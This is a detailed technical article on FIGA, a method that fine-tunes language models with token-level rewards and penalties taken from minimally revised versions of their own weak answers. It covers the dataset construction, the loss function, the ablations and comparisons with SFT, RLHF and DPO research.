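# FIGA: aligning language models with token-level signals from revised answers

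## What FIGA is and what it objects to in learning by imitation

FIGA is a method for fine-tuning language models to better match human preferences. Geyang Guo, Ranchi Zhao, Tianyi Tang, Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen of Renmin University of China introduced it in *Beyond Imitation* in November 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. The method starts with a weak answer from the model itself, called the initial response. A stronger model corrects this answer with as few changes as it can, producing the revised response. FIGA then compares the two to find which tokens (the words or parts of words a language model predicts one at a time) were added and which were removed. Training makes the added tokens more probable and some of the removed ones less probable, and largely ignores the rest.

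### Training by example and training by feedback

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This makes the model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions helpfully.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but trains only on queries paired with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the process this way: "The model never generates anything; it learns to imitate." Every token of the answer counts equally.

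Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses human judgments of answers. People compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score as an estimate of human preference. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The usual algorithm in 2023 was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It limits how far one update can move the language model and trains an additional model, the critic, to help spread the score for a whole answer over its tokens. A penalty normally keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point.

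Direct preference optimization (DPO), also from 2023, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Both probabilities are measured relative to those of a frozen copy of the model from before training.

### The case against copying

Guo and colleagues' first complaint is that SFT trains a model to copy demonstrations without teaching it what makes them good. SFT computes its loss token by token, but it weights every token equally, so a polite opening phrase counts as much as the one fact the user needed.

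FIGA's second objection is that the reference response, the good answer already in a dataset, comes from a human annotator or a system such as ChatGPT and may look nothing like what the model would have written. Because of this gap, called distribution shift, FIGA trains on a corrected version of the model's own answer instead of the reference response.

The third objection is to the methods closest to FIGA, which already learn from good and bad answers without reinforcement learning but use one label for the whole answer. If two long answers to a medical question differ only in the dosage, the label marks one as better without showing that the dosage is the reason, so the model has to learn this from many such pairs. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), a paper on summarising clinical notes, describes this problem in DPO, which tends to reward many tokens in one of two nearly identical texts and penalise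 the same tokens in the other. Up to the first difference, the reward and penalty cancel exactly, because the same token in the same context has the same probability. After it, the contexts differ, so the reward and penalty may not cancel.

Guo and colleagues' objections to RLHF are practical. They describe it as complicated to implement, sensitive to its settings and prone to unstable training, and say it requires keeping three to four models in memory at once. But they credit it with letting the model learn from its own good and bad behaviour, which they find missing in SFT. FIGA is meant to provide this benefit with roughly the same practical demands as SFT. It still needs a reward model, but only to select training examples beforehand.

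*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, last updated in March 2026) contains much of the same diagnosis, but three of FIGA's five authors also co-wrote it, so the agreement is not independent support. Zhao and colleagues class SFT as behaviour cloning, a "local" optimisation of single tokens, and contrast it with RLHF's "global" optimisation of whole texts. They think SFT mainly unlocks abilities a model already has, so demonstrations that go beyond the model's knowledge may teach it to make things up. Differences in style and quality between annotators also affect the training. With RLHF, people only have to compare answers, which is easier than writing them, but the method is inefficient and unstable and depends on a good SFT model to start from. Zhao and colleagues recommend using SFT soon after pre-training, then RLHF to improve on the result. They caution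 in a footnote that this comparison rests mainly on their own opinions and experience.

The survey places FIGA twice under "Alignment without RLHF". It lists FIGA among the ways of generating alignment data with a language model, because FIGA keeps the poor original answer alongside the refined one. It also groups FIGA with the variants of DPO, because of its token-level training objective.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning, 2025–2026

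The complaint about distance has held up best. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured accuracy on the other tasks, along with a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT models copied correct answers from a much larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a descendant of PPO that samples several answers to a question and scores each against the group's average.

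| Model and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

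The figures are percentage points of accuracy, and a negative drop is a small improvement. SFT led to larger gains on instruction following, but in every row it also caused much larger drops elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes during training. When they tried SFT on correct answers the model had written before training, the model still forgot badly. When it wrote a fresh batch at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot only mildly or not at all. This matters for FIGA because it collects the initial responses only once. Its targets start out close to what the model would write, but they stay fixed as the model changes.

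Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result and ran a test that bears on FIGA's penalties. They compared on-policy and offline training on a set of science questions, each with and without negative examples. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, as did the two offline ones, so penalising bad answers made no visible difference to forgetting. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the original's on the new task, did predict forgetting. In a toy problem with images of digits, SFT on the correct labels nearest to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

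So imitation can leave a model's old abilities intact if the imitated text is close enough to the model's own output. This supports the use of revised responses but weakens the case that a model must see what to avoid. The comparison with FIGA is incomplete, though, because Shenfeld and colleagues took their offline negative examples from another model, while FIGA penalises tokens that the model itself produced.

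Whether imitation also generalises worse is less clear than it seemed in early 2025. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested models on a synthetic task called GeneralPoints and in a visual navigation environment. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to rules the models had not seen in training, while SFT struggled outside its training conditions. The models still needed SFT first to stabilise their output format. Two later papers dispute the claim in the title. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning with appropriate data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the original comparisons were made under very uneven conditions. For instance, Chu and colleagues trained on answers without long worked reasoning.

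The most detailed counter-evidence comes from *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), in which Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but worse on everything else.

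But reinforcement learning had generated eight answers per problem, so the comparison was uneven. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match reinforcement learning's total, closed the rest. The best mixture of answers, 90% from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, generalised better than reinforcement learning.

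That result counts against the complaint that copying cannot teach a model what good behaviour is. SFT weighted every token equally and trained mostly on wrong answers, yet it performed about as well as a method that rewards only correct ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still contained correct intermediate steps. The result does limited damage to FIGA's argument, because mathematics has checkable answers, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. The best data also came mostly from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so imitation partly depended on the method it was being compared with. With one answer per problem, copying an improved version of the model itself generalised better than copying the stronger model, which again favours targets close to what the model already produces.

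### How much a whole-answer label carries

Coarse labels may still contain enough information for some purposes, even though one bit can't describe a long answer in much detail. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compare two answers, score the difference and write comments. The survey measures how well each kind of feedback from one annotator predicts the majority's preference. A simple statistical classifier first gets the annotator's binary choice, then the score as well, then a numerical encoding of the written reasoning, and the improvement at each step measures the added information. The binary choice provided most of the information, and the score and written reasoning added only a modest amount.

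The test favors that result because its target is a majority of binary choices, which another binary choice should predict best. The written comments did better on other questions. They carried 0.89 bits of information about how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, compared with roughly zero for shuffled comments. They also pointed, on average, in the same direction as the difference between the rejected and the preferred answer. This alignment was clearest for code and weakest for multilingual tasks.

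The survey suggests that binary labels are enough to push a model in a general direction, and that richer feedback helps when the aim is specific, such as finding where a chain of reasoning goes wrong or enforcing a stylistic requirement. If so, FIGA's token-level signals may add little to making a model broadly more agreeable, but there is a better case for using them to stop a particular kind of error. However, the analysis doesn't show how much edits help, because it covers only written comments. FIGA learns from edits, which the survey treats as a separate kind of feedback.

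### Whether FIGA was the first

Guo and colleagues wrote that FIGA was, to the best of their knowledge, the first attempt to use fine-grained quality signals for aligning language models without reinforcement learning. That claim is too broad. In 2022, Ruibo Liu and colleagues published *Second Thoughts Are Best*, which re-aligned models with human values by learning from text edits. Guo and colleagues cite it as the motivation for using edit distance to find the changed tokens, so neither learning from edits nor this way of locating them began with FIGA. FIGA may still be the first to turn the located changes into rewards and penalties on single tokens without reinforcement learning.

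An earlier method, SALT, did that too. Yao and colleagues (2023) described it a month before FIGA in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*. SALT lines up a model's summary with an edited one. According to *SYNFAC-EDIT*, training then promotes the tokens that match and the tokens that are new, and discourages the others, with a separate weight for each group. Yao and colleagues also tried SALT without human editors, by treating the reference summary as an edit of the model's own. They ran into the distance problem, because 45.59% of tokens counted as changed. They had to post-process the data to bring the share down to 19.07%, and lost about a fifth of the data in doing so.

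FIGA does not cite SALT, which is understandable given the dates. SALT was also a method for summarisation, whereas FIGA aimed at general helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues can fairly claim an early use of token-level rewards and penalties for that broader purpose. They also address the distance problem differently, by having a stronger model write a closer target.

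## Building the training data from a model's weak answers

Guo and colleagues collected the revised responses in a dataset called SubPar Alignment (SPA). Each of its 17,333 examples contains a query, the initial response and the revised response, while the reference response is used only to guide the revision.

The queries come from five public datasets. HH-RLHF contains human judgments of which answers are more helpful or less harmful, and SHP contains 385,000 human preferences between answers that people wrote. Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise has model-written answers to synthetic prompts. ShareGPT contains conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenOrca has answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a wide range of tasks. Guo and colleagues included preference data to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, and ordinary instructions to preserve its ability to solve tasks.

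Alpaca-7b, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, then answered the queries. FIGA later trains this same model, so SPA contains mistakes the model itself made.

### Keeping the weak cases

An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on a fairly small language model called DeBERTa, scores both Alpaca's answer and the reference response. An example stays in the dataset only if it meets all three of these conditions:

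- The initial response scores below 1.
- The reference response scores above 3.
- The reference scores more than 3.5 points higher than the initial response.

Across SPA, Alpaca's answers score −1.07 on average and the references score 3.94. FIGA keeps an example with these scores because both meet their thresholds and they are 5.01 points apart. If the scores were 0.5 and 3.2, both would still meet their thresholds, but FIGA would drop the example because the gap is only 2.7. With an initial score of 0.5, the reference would need to score above 4.0. The gap condition only matters for initial scores between −0.5 and 1, because below −0.5 any reference above 3 already meets it.

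The filter focuses training on queries that Alpaca answers badly and for which a clearly better answer exists. Guo and colleagues set the thresholds based on the distribution of scores. They acknowledge that reward scores can be inaccurate, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text, and the filter inherits those errors.

FIGA sets a minimum gap but no maximum, and later work suggests that very large gaps are a problem. *AIR* (2025), a study of what makes a good preference dataset, found that DPO worked best on pairs with a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points. Average results were 1.29 points higher with these pairs than with small-gap pairs, and 5.42 points higher than with large-gap pairs. *AIR* uses a different scoring scale, so these numbers don't translate into better thresholds for FIGA. FIGA also uses the reference response to measure the gap when filtering, but trains on the revised response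 instead.

### Asking for a small correction

To write the revision prompts, Guo and colleagues read through Alpaca's low-scoring answers and sorted their faults into four kinds. The revision then takes two steps. In the first, gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, sees the query, the weak answer and the reference. It picks the area in which the weak answer does worst: accuracy, detail, structure, or something else, such as harmful or off-topic content. It returns only the letter of its choice, which determines the instructions for the second step:

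- **Accuracy:** replace the faulty content with accurate content from the reference, and keep the structure of the weak answer.
- **Detail:** work in the missing topics and details from the reference, keep the structure, and add nothing that appears in neither answer.
- **Structure:** rephrase the weak answer using the organisation of the reference, for example an overview followed by a point-by-point reply.

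All three prompts also include an instruction to keep the edit distance low, meaning few additions, deletions and substitutions. Guo and colleagues print no prompt for the fourth kind of fault. Because the first step allows only one choice, an answer that is wrong and also lacks detail may have only one of those faults repaired.

The result is a compromise between quality and closeness:

| | Initial response | Revised response | Reference response |
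|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward score | −1.07 | 1.78 | 3.94 |
| Average edits from the initial response | – | 39.38 | 75.69 |

The revision recovers 2.85 of the 5.01 points between the initial response and the reference, or about 57%, with about 52% of the edits. On average, each edit therefore improves quality only slightly more than it would in a full rewrite to the reference. The benefit of using the revision instead of the reference must come from staying close to Alpaca's own writing.

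Stopping halfway also makes the targets look mediocre. The average revised response scores 1.78, so it would fail the filter's test for a good answer, a score above 3. Its lead over the initial response would also fail the gap test. The published procedure has no filter after the revision, so a botched correction goes into the dataset.

A model can learn from mediocre answers if it also sees worse ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Llama 3 models on pairs in which even the better answer came from a weaker model. SFT on the better answers made the Llama models worse, but DPO on the same pairs improved them. FIGA's situation is easier because its revised responses score well above Alpaca's originals, and it also penalises some of the tokens that the revision removed.

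The revisions were cheap. Guo and colleagues report that revising an example took an average of 952 input tokens and 143 output tokens. At $0.001 per thousand input tokens and $0.002 per thousand output tokens, that is about an eighth of a cent per example and $21.45 for the whole dataset. The estimate covers only the calls to gpt-3.5-turbo, not the computing needed to run Alpaca and the reward model or the human work behind the source datasets.

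### Leaving out a step

Guo and colleagues retrained Alpaca on several altered versions of the data. The average score here combines the reward model's rating with six benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7b as it was) | 31.7 |
| Full SPA, about 17,000 examples | 34.9 |
| No reward filter | 32.1 |
| References instead of revisions | 31.1 |
| 3,971 preference examples | 30.5 |
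| 3,971 instruction examples | 32.8 |
| 4,000 examples from SPA | 31.8 |
| 8,000 examples from SPA | 33.4 |

The reward model scored the references much higher than the revisions, yet training towards the references left Alpaca slightly worse than before. Even by the reward model's scores, the model trained on revisions did better, with 4.62 against 4.39 for the one trained on references. Choosing targets by quality alone can therefore make a model worse when those targets are far from what it would write.

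Removing the filter wiped out most of the gain, probably because training then includes answers that needed little correction or references that are poor guides. But the experiment drops all of the filter's three conditions at once, so it can't show which of them matters.

Training on preference data alone lowered the average score below that of Alpaca without further training. Compared with the same number of instruction examples, preference data produced a higher reward score (4.42 against 4.35) but worse results on all six benchmarks. A mixed sample of about the same size had an average between the two, at 31.8. Judging alignment data by a reward model is therefore risky, because the reward score can rise while the model gets worse at other things.

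With that mixed sample, training on 4,000 examples barely improved scores on average. Scores were still rising at 17,000 examples, so a larger dataset might have helped further.

These differences are less certain than they look from the averages. Guo and colleagues report a single score for each variant, with no error bars. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accounts for more than half of the drop when either the filter or the revisions are missing, and for most of the gain between 8,000 and 17,000 examples. The evidence for the revisions is stronger than the evidence for the filter, because all seven components of the average got worse without revisions.

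### Small edits or a better teacher

Another possible explanation for the revisions' success is that ChatGPT wrote all of them, whereas the references came from a mixture of people and models. Alpaca may have benefited from the more consistent source, and the small number of edits may have mattered little.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that separates the two. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. GPT-4-turbo then lightly revised each answer without a reference, a method they call CLAIR. For a control dataset, "Stronger Preferred", GPT-4-turbo answered the same prompts from scratch. In both datasets, the worse answer in each pair comes from Llama and the better one from GPT-4-turbo, so the teacher is the same and only the amount of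 rewriting differs.

They tested the trained models on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45% on the June 2024 version. Most of their training methods were related to DPO, including their own APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. With APO-zero, the small edits raised Llama's score by 7.65 points, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, while the freshly written answers lowered it by 1.70 points. With DPO, the small edits raised the score by 0.55 points and the fresh answers lowered it by 5.00, so a better teacher was not enough to improve Llama with either method.

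The headline gain overstates the typical result because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark. Averaged over all 18, APO-zero gained 2.93 points with small edits and lost 2.72 with fresh answers. On a second benchmark, in which a language model compares answers, the best result came from pairs of Llama's own answers that GPT-4-turbo had only ranked, rather than from CLAIR.

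Plain SFT reversed the order. On the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, training on GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers gained up to 5.05 points, while training on its light revisions gained up to 2.70. A model that only imitates seems to gain more from the better text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that when training contrasts two answers, the model can learn from any difference between them, including differences unrelated to quality, and light revisions contain fewer of these. The revisions were light only by comparison, since CLAIR's better and worse answers were 1,108 character edits apart on average, against 1,607 for the fresh answers.

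This is good evidence, from a newer model and with a proper control, for the way FIGA builds its data. It also suggests that the revisions help little unless they are contrasted with the initial response. It doesn't test FIGA's token-level training, since all of these methods treat an answer as a whole.

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses nearly the same method. It has a language model revise the worse answer in a pair, with the better one as a guide, then uses the result for DPO. The reasoning is that two answers written independently are only weakly related, so comparing them gives a poor signal.

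The reviser may not need to be a stronger model either. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), models that handle both images and text revise their own wrong answers with the help of a reference, and a separate check, which FIGA lacks, confirms that the revisions are correct. These revisions were almost as predictable to the original models as their own unaided answers. Training on them matched SFT on the target task and caused far less forgetting.

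### Edits that a model should not learn from

Even a small, correct edit can teach a model to make things up if it adds information the model didn't have, just as a demonstration that goes beyond the model's knowledge can. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied this problem in AI-drafted medical notes that clinicians then edit. In a private collection of 30,000 patient visits, they estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that the model's input doesn't support. For instance, a clinician might add a recent lab result that wasn't in the input. The estimate is rough because it relies on an automatic tagger, which flagged 57% of the notes, and on one researcher's check of 20 of those, which judged 80% to be true cases.

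Because real edits of this kind aren't public, Jeong and colleagues simulated them for their training experiments. Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters drafted summaries of hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. This is close to FIGA's revision step, with the clinician's summary as the reference response, but the goal was a full match, with no attempt to limit the number of edits.

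SFT on the edited summaries made the models cover more of what clinicians consider important, but it also made them invent more facts. For Qwen-2.5-7B, overlap with the clinician's medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while factual accuracy, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. Accuracy recovered to about 3.3, and overlap was still 0.371. Undoing only half of the unsupported edits brought accuracy to about 2.4, so a filter that misses many of them still helps somewhat.

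Nurse practitioners who compared summaries of ten hospital stays broadly agreed. In eight cases, they judged the model trained on raw edits less faithful to the patient's records than the untrained model. In nine, they judged the model trained without the unsupported edits at least as faithful as the untrained one. But the quality of the filter matters. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the filter, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.9.

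Jeong and colleagues criticise earlier work on SALT for assuming that every edit a clinician makes is good training material. FIGA makes a similar assumption about ChatGPT's edits. Its prompt for missing detail forbids ChatGPT from inventing anything, but allows it to copy any detail from the reference, even if Alpaca has no basis for it.

FIGA's filter can't catch this because it scores whole answers before they are revised. The clinical filter wouldn't transfer directly either, since it checks each edit against the patient's records, and most chatbot questions come with no such records. A version for FIGA would have to test whether Alpaca has already learned the fact an edit adds, something Guo and colleagues did not try.

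## Turning edits into token weights and training on them

FIGA next compares the initial response Ŷ with the revised response Ỹ to find the tokens that differ. It then gives every token a weight and trains Alpaca on the weighted tokens.

### From edits to weights

FIGA finds the changes with edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which counts each addition, deletion or substitution of a token as one edit. The standard algorithm fills in a table with the fewest edits needed to turn the first i tokens of Ŷ into the first j tokens of Ỹ, for every i and j. It computes each entry from a neighbouring one by deleting a token, adding a token or pairing two tokens, and a pair counts as an edit only if the tokens differ. Tracing the route with the fewest edits back through the table labels every token as added, deleted, substituted or unchanged.

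Two functions turn these labels into weights, one for each response:

| Function | Response | Weight of changed tokens | Weight of unchanged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| r̃ | Revised (Ỹ) | α, for additions and substitutions | γ |
| r̂ | Initial (Ŷ) | β, for deletions and substitutions | 0 |

Guo and colleagues set α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0. The weights then enter the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

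$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\tilde r(\tilde y_t,t)\,\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid \tilde y_{<t},X)\;+\;\sum_{t}\hat r(\hat y_t,t)\,\log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t},X)$$

Here X is the query, and π_θ is the model's probability for a token given the query and the earlier tokens of the same response. The first sum is the SFT loss, restricted to the tokens that ChatGPT introduced. The second sum has the opposite sign, so reducing it makes the removed tokens less probable. Setting α and γ to 1 and β to 0 gives ordinary SFT on the revised response.

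Unchanged tokens have no weight, but they still provide context for predicting the others. Because FIGA neither rewards nor penalizes them, it avoids a problem that *SYNFAC-EDIT* describes in DPO, where rewards and penalties on shared text may stop cancelling after the point where the two responses first differ.

### One substitution, worked through

As an invented example, suppose Alpaca writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and ChatGPT changes the last word to "Canberra". Treat each city name as one token. Canberra gets a weight of 1, Sydney gets 0.5, and the rest get 0. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.2 and Sydney 0.6, the loss is

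−ln 0.2 + 0.5 × ln 0.6 = 1.609 − 0.255 = 1.354.

The effect on the model is easiest to see in its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a logit rises, and a training step moves the logit in the direction opposite to the gradient.

| Token | Probability | Gradient from reward | Gradient from penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
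| Canberra | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Sydney | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| All others together | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The step therefore raises Canberra, lowers Sydney and slightly lowers all other tokens. Most of the push against Sydney comes from rewarding Canberra, because the probabilities must add up to one. The penalty adds 0.2 to the push against Sydney, but half of the matching upward push goes to other wrong tokens instead of Canberra.

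If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, Canberra would end up with a probability of about 0.51 and Sydney with about 0.28. Without the penalty, the probabilities would be about 0.46 and 0.34. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes parameters that all tokens share, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Why FIGA spares unlikely tokens

FIGA penalises a removed token only if its negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of its probability) is below 0.6, which means a probability above about 0.55. FIGA would penalise Sydney at a probability of 0.6, but not at 0.5. Only one token at each position can have a probability above half, so FIGA penalises a removed token only when it was the model's first choice.

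Guo and colleagues added the threshold because training on negative examples is unstable in practice. The instability arises because the penalty term, β ln p, has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the loss further by making an improbable token even less probable. The reward term, −ln p, can't go below zero, and the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the token's logit, 1 − p, shrinks as the token becomes likely.

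The penalty pushes the token's logit down with a force of β(1 − p), which grows as the token becomes less likely. The force is 0.2 at a probability of 0.6, 0.45 at 0.1, and almost 0.5 at 0.01. In the example, even after the model had learned to answer "Canberra" almost every time, the penalty would still push "Sydney" down with nearly the maximum force.

Penalizing a token also shifts its probability to other tokens. The penalty raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so likely tokens gain the most, whether or not they are right. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called the resulting problem in DPO the squeezing effect. As *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it, training drains probability from every answer except the one the model is most confident in. *Learning Dynamics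 of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that produce little loss but still leave an oversized penalty. FIGA's threshold crudely excludes such cases token by token.

How much the threshold protects depends on when FIGA applies it. If FIGA checks once, before training, Sydney qualifies at 0.6 and the penalty continues even after Sydney's probability falls to 0.01. If FIGA checks at every step, the penalty stops as soon as Sydney drops below 0.55, and the penalty's push never exceeds about 0.23. The paper doesn't specify which. Its pseudocode locates the changed tokens again on every pass through the data but leaves out the threshold.

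The instructions in the code repository, RUCAIBox's *FIGA* (2024), don't settle the matter either. They require users to replace two files in transformers, a widely used software library. One defines the Llama model and normally computes its loss, so a check at every step would naturally go there, but this is only circumstantial evidence.

The threshold also works poorly for mistakes that are several tokens long. Suppose the model splits Sydney into "Syd" and "ney", and gives "Syd" a probability of 0.4 and "ney" a probability of 0.99 after it. FIGA would ignore "Syd", which commits the model to the wrong city, and penalise "ney", which completes the name. At 0.99 the push is only 0.005, so it does little harm but also barely corrects the mistake.

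### What each part contributes

Guo and colleagues retrained Alpaca with different token weights and evaluated the results with the same average score they used in their tests of the data. Alpaca scored 31.7 before training.

| Tokens rewarded | Removed tokens penalised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens (full method) | Probability above 0.55 | 34.9 |
| New tokens | None | 34.2 |
| New tokens | Probability of 0.55 or less | 29.3 |
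| New tokens | All | 28.1 |
| New tokens, plus unchanged ones at γ = 0.3 | Probability above 0.55 | 33.0 |
| New tokens found by bag of words | None | 32.7 |
| Tokens weighted by ChatGPT's scores | None | 31.4 |
| Tokens that ChatGPT scored above zero | None | 31.6 |

Rewarding the new tokens accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that FIGA gains over Alpaca, and the penalty adds the other 0.7. Without the threshold, penalising every removed token left the model 3.6 points worse than before training. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 39.2% to 28.1%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

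Even the 0.7-point gain is uncertain, because it comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA, which rose by 5 points with the penalty while the changes in the other six components roughly cancelled out. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, so one would hope that penalising confident mistakes would raise its score. However, its scores also varied more than those of any other benchmark, from 21.7 to 42.0 across these variants.

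Reducing β to 0.2 gave an average of 34.2, the same as with no penalty. The table with that result lists the standard settings a second time, with an average of 34.7 instead of 34.9. If that row is a rerun, the difference gives a rough idea of the noise. Guo and colleagues conclude that the exact value of β matters little.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found a similar split in DPO when it separated the effect of raising preferred answers from that of lowering rejected ones. On data like the training set, raising preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its targets. Lowering rejected answers shaped behaviour on unfamiliar data, later in training, and may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. FIGA's averages might not show such a benefit.

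The case for imitating selectively looks stronger. Giving unchanged tokens a weight of only 0.3 lowered the score by 1.9 points, although TruthfulQA again accounts for most of the loss. The method for finding new tokens also matters. The bag-of-words variant and the two that use ChatGPT's scores ran without a penalty, so they should be compared with the 34.2 that edit distance scored without one. On that basis, edit distance is 1.5 points ahead of bag of words and at least 2.6 ahead of the ChatGPT variants.

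The bag-of-words method counts a token as new only if it appears nowhere in the initial response. If Alpaca wrote "Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital" and ChatGPT swapped the two names, this method would reward nothing, whereas edit distance would count two substitutions. For the other two variants, ChatGPT rated from 0 to 5 how much each word improved the answer. One of them also gave every word ChatGPT didn't mention a weight of 0.3, so it partly repeats the mistake of imitating unchanged text.

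Guo and colleagues also tried basing the weights on the reward model's scores for whole answers, which lowered the average to 33.4. They attribute the drop to inaccuracies in the scores.

### An edit is not always a correction

Edit distance shows where two texts differ, but a difference isn't necessarily a fault. FIGA's prompt for missing detail allows ChatGPT to replace words in the weak answer with synonyms from the reference. If Alpaca gave the original word a high probability, FIGA penalises that word even though it wasn't wrong. Restructuring causes a similar problem, because edit distance has no operation for moving text. When ChatGPT moves a good sentence to the top of an answer, some of its words can count as deleted in one place and added in another.

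FIGA can also miss real mistakes. If "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is revised to "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney", the smallest edit is to insert "Canberra, not" before "Sydney". "Sydney" then counts as unchanged, so FIGA doesn't penalise it.

These errors matter more for the penalty than for the reward, because penalising a harmless synonym discourages something the model was doing well, while rewarding one teaches it another acceptable word. This may partly explain why the penalty adds so little.

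### When preferred answers become less likely

Penalties can also lower the probability of the answer that training is supposed to encourage. DPO raises the preferred answer's probability only relative to the rejected answer's, so its loss can fall while both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

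They reproduced it by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted to "No" and "Never". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

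Razin and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the two answers similarly. "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. The rest of the update follows the difference between the two representations, which may point towards something unrelated or opposite in meaning. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers from the data prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term for the preferred answer.

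FIGA makes its two responses as similar as it can, which does not necessarily conflict with their advice to train on clearly distinct answers. They measure similarity using the model's representations, and overlap in tokens did not identify the harmful pairs. FIGA also has some protection because its loss directly rewards the new tokens, and does so more strongly if their probability falls. This protection would also explain why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' light revisions helped far more with APO-zero, which rewards the better answer directly, than with DPO.

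### Choosing penalties by their side effects

In *GAW-PO* (October 2026), Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues suggest another reason why preferred answers lose probability. A rejected answer usually contains correct facts, valid calculations and suitable formatting that the preferred answer also needs. DPO penalises the whole rejected answer, so it also suppresses behaviour that the model should keep. GAW-PO estimates this harm for each rejected token and weakens the penalty where the harm would be greatest.

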